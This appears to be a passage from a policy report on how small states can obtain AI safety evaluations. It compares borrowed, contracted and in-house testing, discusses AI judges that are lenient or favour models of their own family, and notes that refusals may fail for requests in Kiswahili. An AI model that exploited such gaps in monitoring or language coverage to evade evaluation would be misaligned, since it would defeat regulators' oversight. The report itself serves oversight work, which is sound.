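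Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for computers or model access had at most partial independence by their measure. This is partly true by definition, because the measure includes the ability to run and repeat tests. But computing is not necessarily the main obstacle for small projects. A Ugandan team needed about 20 hours of processor time for one study of speech recognition, and a South African team used university hardware and rented computers, with no outside funding.

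A member that only translates and scores learns something useful, but it may not be able to repeat the test when the next model comes out. Kenya's institute would gain more from running one small part of an exercise itself. A state that relies on other states' evaluations also accepts their choice of subjects. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has stated that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026). That is normal for a government body, but another state can't assume that its own concerns will get the same attention.

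### Which results travel

Findings about what a model can do apply more reliably in other countries than findings about what it refuses to do. If AISI finds that a model can break into a company network, an attacker in Nairobi with access to the same model can probably use it for that too, by writing in English if necessary. But if AISI finds that the model refuses to help, a request in Kiswahili might still succeed. A small state can therefore treat a foreign institute's finding of a dangerous capability as a warning, but it should retest refusals in local languages.

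Differences in law also affect results. Canada's annotators found that one prompt in the multilingual test, meant to get a model to infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, was harmless under Canadian law because the copyright had expired. A model that helped would have failed the test in one country for doing something legal in another. Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation isn't enough.

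How people use a system matters most for products like the triage app. A foreign test of the underlying model won't cover the filters the vendor added, the way local patients describe breathlessness, or the distance to the nearest hospital. The ministry can borrow the foreign test's design and perhaps some of its cases, but it has to run the test itself.

Free tools have made it much cheaper for a state to run its own evaluations. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes how Inspect runs and scores tests and keeps detailed records. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research gave up its own system after trying Inspect for three months, and METR built its testing platform on Inspect. Other governments use it too.

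Besides the software, the regulator needs somewhere safe to run untrusted code, a way to record and pay for its queries to vendors' models, and hardware for any open-weight models it tests. The institute's playbook, published in June 2026, explains how AISI set these up, but the regulator still needs an engineer to set up its own.

If many states rely on the same public tests, they may also share the same mistakes. A faulty scoring rule could make a model look safe in ten countries at once, and their matching results would seem to confirm that it was safe. A small regulator should therefore borrow the software but write some test cases of its own and keep them secret.

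### AI agents as evaluators

An AI agent could write a thousand variants of an asthma case, send them to the app, score the answers and draft a report overnight, which could help a regulator with only two evaluators. Agents are already useful for writing and sending the cases, since a poor case usually does little harm and a clinician can discard it. Scoring is riskier because an error there changes the result.

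In the network's test of agents, two AI judges disagreed with human annotators in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and they were usually too lenient. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. But Seah and colleagues' results suggest that a regulator working in a less common language should check its judge in that language before trusting it.

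A lenient AI judge can bias a result without anyone noticing. Suppose the triage app misses 60 of 1,000 emergencies and the judge spots only 42 of these errors. The ministry would report an error rate of 4.2% instead of 6%. If clinicians rescored 200 randomly chosen answers from the 958 the judge had passed, they would expect to find about four more errors. From that, a statistician could estimate that the judge had missed about 19 in all. The estimate would be rough, but it would take two clinicians a few days instead of several weeks.

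An agent's findings can also depend on the information its operators give it. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports experiments with Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another. Giving the auditing model a codebase as background sometimes reduced the amount of bad behaviour it provoked. A ministry that gave its agent more material to help it could therefore get a more reassuring report on the same system.

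AI judges may also favour related models. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) cites a study of 2,245 job applicants' profiles in which AI evaluators preferred applications written by models from their own family, with a measured bias of 67% to 82%. Hiring differs greatly from safety testing, but the result is a good reason not to let a vendor's model grade a product built on the same model. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that agreement between a judge and the model it assesses is not independent verification. Using several judges helps only if they are chosen fairly, because a panel could be constructed to favour one family, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes.

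The new dependence on vendors creates risks besides bias. If the ministry's agent runs on a frontier company's servers, the company could see the secret test cases, raise the price, or replace the model, which would make this year's scores no longer comparable with last year's. It might also block requests that resemble attacks, which evaluators have to make. The company's government could cut off access to both the agent and the product it evaluates on the same day.

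The ministry can avoid much of this by running an open-weight judge on its own hardware and keeping the same version for as long as it needs comparable results. This judge may be less capable, in which case the clinicians would have to check more of its scores. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) recommends evaluating the auditing agents regularly and recording which versions and instructions an audit used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly recommends that regulators treat automated findings as hypotheses until people or further tests confirm them. Agents let a small team test more, but someone on the team still has to be able to recognize a wrong result.

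### Four ways to get an evaluation

The table compares the options for a small state. "Contracted" means the state chooses the evaluator, while "vendor-paid" means the vendor chooses and pays the evaluator.

| | Independence | Skill | Access | Cost to the state | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | High from the vendor, less so from ministers | Best on local language and use; weak on rare specialities | Whatever the law or a contract secures | High fixed cost, then cheap per test | Good if staff stay |
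| Contracted | Fairly high if someone back-checks the work | Wide choice for common tests, little for frontier models | Often needs the vendor's consent | A fee per test, plus supervision | Good if the state owns the test cases |
| Vendor-paid | Low, unless the evaluator values its reputation more than the next contract | Often high | Often the deepest | Almost nothing | Ends when the vendor chooses |
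| Borrowed | High from the vendor, but the lender sets the priorities | High on shared risks, low on local ones | The lender's, though the borrower may see only a summary | Low, apart from staff to interpret it | Ends if the lender stops testing or loses access |

Vendor-paid evaluation rates higher in the table than its reputation might suggest, because METR has access at Anthropic that no small state could buy. A state should read such reports and use their warnings, but it shouldn't approve a product based on one.

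Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's national accreditation service could certify domestic firms to evaluate AI in critical infrastructure, to make contracted evaluation easier. Each ministry would then not have to assess every contractor itself. A state with only two or three such firms would gain less, since it would have little choice of contractor.

### A small state with 40 evaluations a year

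Suppose a state of a few million people uses 40 AI systems in its public services and wants each evaluated every year. Outside firms do all 40 evaluations, and the regulator back-checks eight of them at random, or 20%, the same share as in the Gujarat experiment. If each check takes three person-months, the regulator needs 24 person-months a year, or two full-time evaluators.

Two evaluators is a minimum, because the calculation assumes that nobody takes leave or attends a course. If each evaluator has ten working months a year, the eight checks need 2.4 people. If one of the two resigns and the regulator takes six months to replace them, it can do only six checks and the rate falls to 15%.

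The regulator also needs a lawyer and an engineer to write the contracts, choose the firms and make sure the state owns the test cases. A statistician and a second engineer test local uses, with clinicians or teachers on loan for a few weeks at a time. Two more staff handle incidents, since one person can't be on call all year. Someone also has to read foreign institutes' reports and check whether they cover the versions in use at home. That makes nine people, who would cost about $1.1 million a year at the top of the AI Office's pay range and probably much less at local salaries.

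Outsourcing reduces the state's staff by only six people if an original evaluation also takes three person-months. Ten in-house evaluators could then do all 40 evaluations in a year. Outsourcing replaces eight of them but requires two people to manage the contracts. The better reason to buy evaluations is that ten permanent employees could hardly cover medicine, education, lending and security at once.

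If AI agents halved the time for a check, the two evaluators could do 16 checks a year and raise the rate to 40%. Cutting the team to one instead would be a mistake, because nobody would be left to notice that person's errors.

The state could also check its riskiest systems every year instead of choosing entirely at random. If five of the eight checks always went to systems such as the triage app, only three would be left for the other 35 systems, and fewer than one in ten of those would be checked. Their auditors would soon realize how unlikely a check was. The regulator could make checks more likely by doing a few more, but that would take time from its other work.

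Even with purely random checks, the team would miss many false reports. If a check has a 50% chance of exposing a false report, an auditor who files one every year has a 73% chance of going undetected for three years. The system relies on a penalty large enough to deter false reports. Two serious incidents in the same month would also occupy most of the engineers and delay the checks.

The team also could not examine a frontier model in depth. Even at the low end of the range that Stein and colleagues' experts gave, one thorough evaluation would occupy all nine people for almost five months, and they would still lack specialists in biological weapons and access to the model before its release. At the high end it would take them nearly four years, and by then the vendor would almost certainly have replaced the model.
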